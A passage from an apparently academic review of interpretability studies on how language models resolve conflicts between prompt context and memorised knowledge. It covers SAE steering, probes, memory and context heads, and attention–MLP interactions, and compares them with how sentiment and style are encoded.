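In a companion paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used these findings to steer whether the model relies on the passage or its memory. They converted the residual stream into sparse autoencoder features and selected those that best predicted which source the model would use. To steer towards memory, the method subtracts each passage feature's current value, capped at its usual value, and adds enough to each memory feature to raise it to its usual value. For example, it subtracts 2 from a passage feature that is at 2 and usually at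 3, and adds 3 to a memory feature that is at 1 and usually at 4. It then multiplies the whole edit by a chosen strength and applies it only to the last token of the prompt, in a few layers.

The table gives the percentage of NQSwap questions on which the models gave the intended answer:

| Model | Memory answer, unsteered | Steered to memory | Passage answer, unsteered | Steered to passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
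| Llama-2-7B | 22.2 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.3 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 73.8 |

Editing one layer at a time in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B worked best in the middle layers, where conflicts were also easiest to detect. Both steps of the edit were necessary. Removing features without adding any made the model give neither answer, and adding features without removing any worked worse than no steering.

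The steering experiment also suggests that the two signals overlap. Steering Llama-3-8B towards memory at layer 15 immediately made the conflict harder to detect, while steering it towards the passage made the conflict easier to detect. The conflict probe may therefore partly detect which answer the model is likely to give. Without steering, Llama-3-8B gave the memorised answer to only 27% of the prompts with a conflict. If it nearly always gives that answer when the passage supports it, a probe that detected only whether the model would give the memorised answer would be right about 87% of the time, close to the reported 90%. However, the conflict signal peaked before the choice was easiest to read, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

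Later work on computer code found that the signal for a model's choice between the prompt and its memory depends heavily on the kind of task. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters prompts claiming, for instance, that a Python function the model had just used no longer existed. They also asked questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, with false answers in the prompt. They trained probes on the residual stream to predict whether an answer would follow the prompt or the model's memory.

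When probes were trained and tested on the same kind of task, accuracy rose towards the last layers. When a probe was trained on the questions and tested on code, accuracy stayed close to 50% at most layers. The main exception was the 8B model, where it reached 80.65% between layers 18 and 21. This figure is the highest of many layers and measures how accurately the probe predicted which source the answer relied on, although the abstract describes it as the accuracy of detecting conflicts. The result suggests that the larger model has a partly general signal, but that most of what the probes used was specific to one task. Steering along the probe directions changed the source in at most 23% of cases, averaged over both directions, and in 12.6% when the direction from a probe trained on questions was applied to code in the 8B model.

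### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues examined whether different heads supply the competing answers, which probes on whole attention layers cannot show. They used prompts about capital cities and GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. They zeroed the outputs of attention or MLP layers, five consecutive layers at a time, at one part of the prompt at a time. MLP layers mattered mainly early in the model, while attention at the last token mattered in the middle and late layers. They concluded that early MLP layers add information about the words in the prompt and later attention layers carry the answer to the last token.

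When the model was about to say "Paris", blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking its attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. The last token therefore seems to get the remembered answer from the country's position and the false answer from the city's position.

Jin and colleagues found that some heads in the middle and late layers mostly promoted the remembered answer, while others mostly promoted the answer in the prompt. They called these memory heads and context heads, and suggested that the same head might not play both roles. They identified the heads by path patching and set the outputs of one group to zero. Averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from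 the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using questions about capital cities also affected answers to other questions, but often less. For example, when GPT-2 XL had to name the country a place is in, its use of memory rose only from 37% to 51%.

A year later, Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that a head's role can reverse when the prompt changes. Using a Gemma model with 26 layers, they compared a single false sentence with a longer, coherent passage supporting the same false answer. Removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. Of the four heads whose removal raised this probability most with the single sentence, two had the opposite effect with the passage.

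The researchers also looked for layers whose removal favoured the remembered answer in every kind of prompt they tested, including prompts with no conflict. They found six among the 26 attention layers and one among the 26 MLP layers. The effects of removing useful heads were not additive. Removing the best three heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24 in prompts with a coherent passage, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

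The name "context head" therefore has the same limits as "sentiment head": it describes a role in one kind of prompt.

### Contradictions within memory

Attention also appears important when the contradiction is in the training data rather than the prompt. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on short biographies of fictional people. Each of 1,000 people had two biographies that named different universities or employers. The models then completed sentences such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

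In GPT-2 XL, the components' direct contributions to the two competing answers were strongest from layer 21 onwards, and stronger in attention layers than in MLP layers. This model and a copy trained on the same people, but with only one biography each, grew more certain of their predictions at the same rate until layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy became almost completely certain, while the model with contradictory training became less certain. The other three models also became uncertain only in their last few layers.

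Patching the attention output of the best single layer with activations from a different, consistent biography changed GPT-2 XL's answer 24% of the time. Patching 30 heads chosen separately for each person, from anywhere in the model, changed it 77% of the time. These heads varied from person to person. Patching only the heads that ranked highly for at least half of the people succeeded 5% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 3% to 29% of the time on contradictory facts about real people and events. This is evidence that no small group of heads handles every such contradiction, although a better search might still find one.

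Pham and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers, so their evidence that attention matters more comes from direct contributions, which can understate the role of MLP layers.

### Attention that acts through MLP layers

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, intervened on both kinds of component in models that process text and images. Each prompt combined a false written statement with a question about a person, building or artwork, which the prompt either named in text or showed in a picture. Most models answered from memory more often when shown a picture, though the size of the effect varied greatly. Asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed little difference.

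For their interventions, the researchers chose three models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and measured which answer each one favoured by

M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(answer in the prompt)

If the remembered answer has a probability of 0.6 and the prompt's answer 0.2, M is about 1.1. M can also change when a model shifts towards an unrelated answer, but the researchers found that this had little effect on their results.

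The first experiment ablated five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the tokens for the name or picture. With a picture, M fell most when the ablated layers were early to middle ones, so these layers were helping the model recall the stored fact. With a name, the same ablation had much less effect. MLP layers might matter less for names, or attention to the false statement might already have weakened their recall of the fact.

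To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers prevented the tokens of the name from attending to the false statement. M rose sharply, and the models favoured the remembered answer much more. When the researchers repeated the experiment but kept the MLP outputs at those tokens as they had been before attention was blocked, most of the rise disappeared. Attention to the statement therefore affects the answer largely by changing what later MLP layers write. Measuring only the heads' direct contributions would miss this effect.

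With pictures, blocking attention had only a small effect. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model takes longer to recognise what a picture shows, so the false statement cannot suppress recall in time. In support of this, they inserted the picture's activations from a late layer into the first layer, which gave the model more layers to process them. Answers from memory became less common, in some cases nearly as rare as with names.

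This is the most direct comparison of heads and MLP layers among these conflict studies, and it shows that the contributions of the two are hard to separate. They may also be hard to separate for negated sentiment. But these interventions tested factual recall, and nobody has shown that attention suppresses MLP layers in this way for sentiment or style.

### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

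A model can encode that pieces of evidence conflict and still give the wrong answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts with several conflicting pieces of evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear probes separated most kinds of conflict from consistent evidence with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. But the model answered correctly only 19.5% to 27.5% of the time on the three kinds of conflict with a single right answer.

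Llama scored lowest on conflicts that depend on dates, which were among the kinds that probes could detect earliest in the network. A model may encode that two dated statements disagree without identifying which one applies to the question. Models relied too much on whichever evidence came first. Llama's accuracy on date conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7% when its activations were steered towards the average of those it produced for each piece of evidence alone.

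Other studies found similar gaps when probing for different labels. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used probes to detect corrupted context almost perfectly in chains of arithmetic problems, but the same probes revealed little about whether the final answer was right. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) probed for the right answer itself in prompts with competing values. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

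In these results, the probe read information that the model needed for the task. The right value was still present in the last layer when the model answered incorrectly. Robbani found a related gap for demographic groups, where the most faithful locations had little effect on the answers. For a text attribute, the equivalent would be a model that carries a clear signal for sarcasm but still classifies a sarcastic review as praise.

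### Where the analogy stops

A knowledge conflict occurs when a prompt contradicts what a model has stored in its weights. "Critics hated *The Godfather*" is therefore a conflict only for a model that has learned otherwise. Sentiment, style and topic, however, can be read from the text alone, so a scathing review of the film is negative whatever the model has learned about its reputation.

The depth at which a conflict signal appears is therefore weak evidence of where text attributes are encoded. To detect a conflict, a model has to retrieve a fact and compare it with the prompt, so it is unsurprising that the probes in Llama-3-8B did no better than chance in the early layers. A sentiment or emotion probe can do well in much earlier layers by relying on words such as "horrible" or "furious".

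In most of these experiments, the model chooses between two short answers, and one edit at the last token of the prompt can decide the outcome. A formal or humorous style, however, has to affect word choice throughout a reply, and each word also depends on the words the model has already written.
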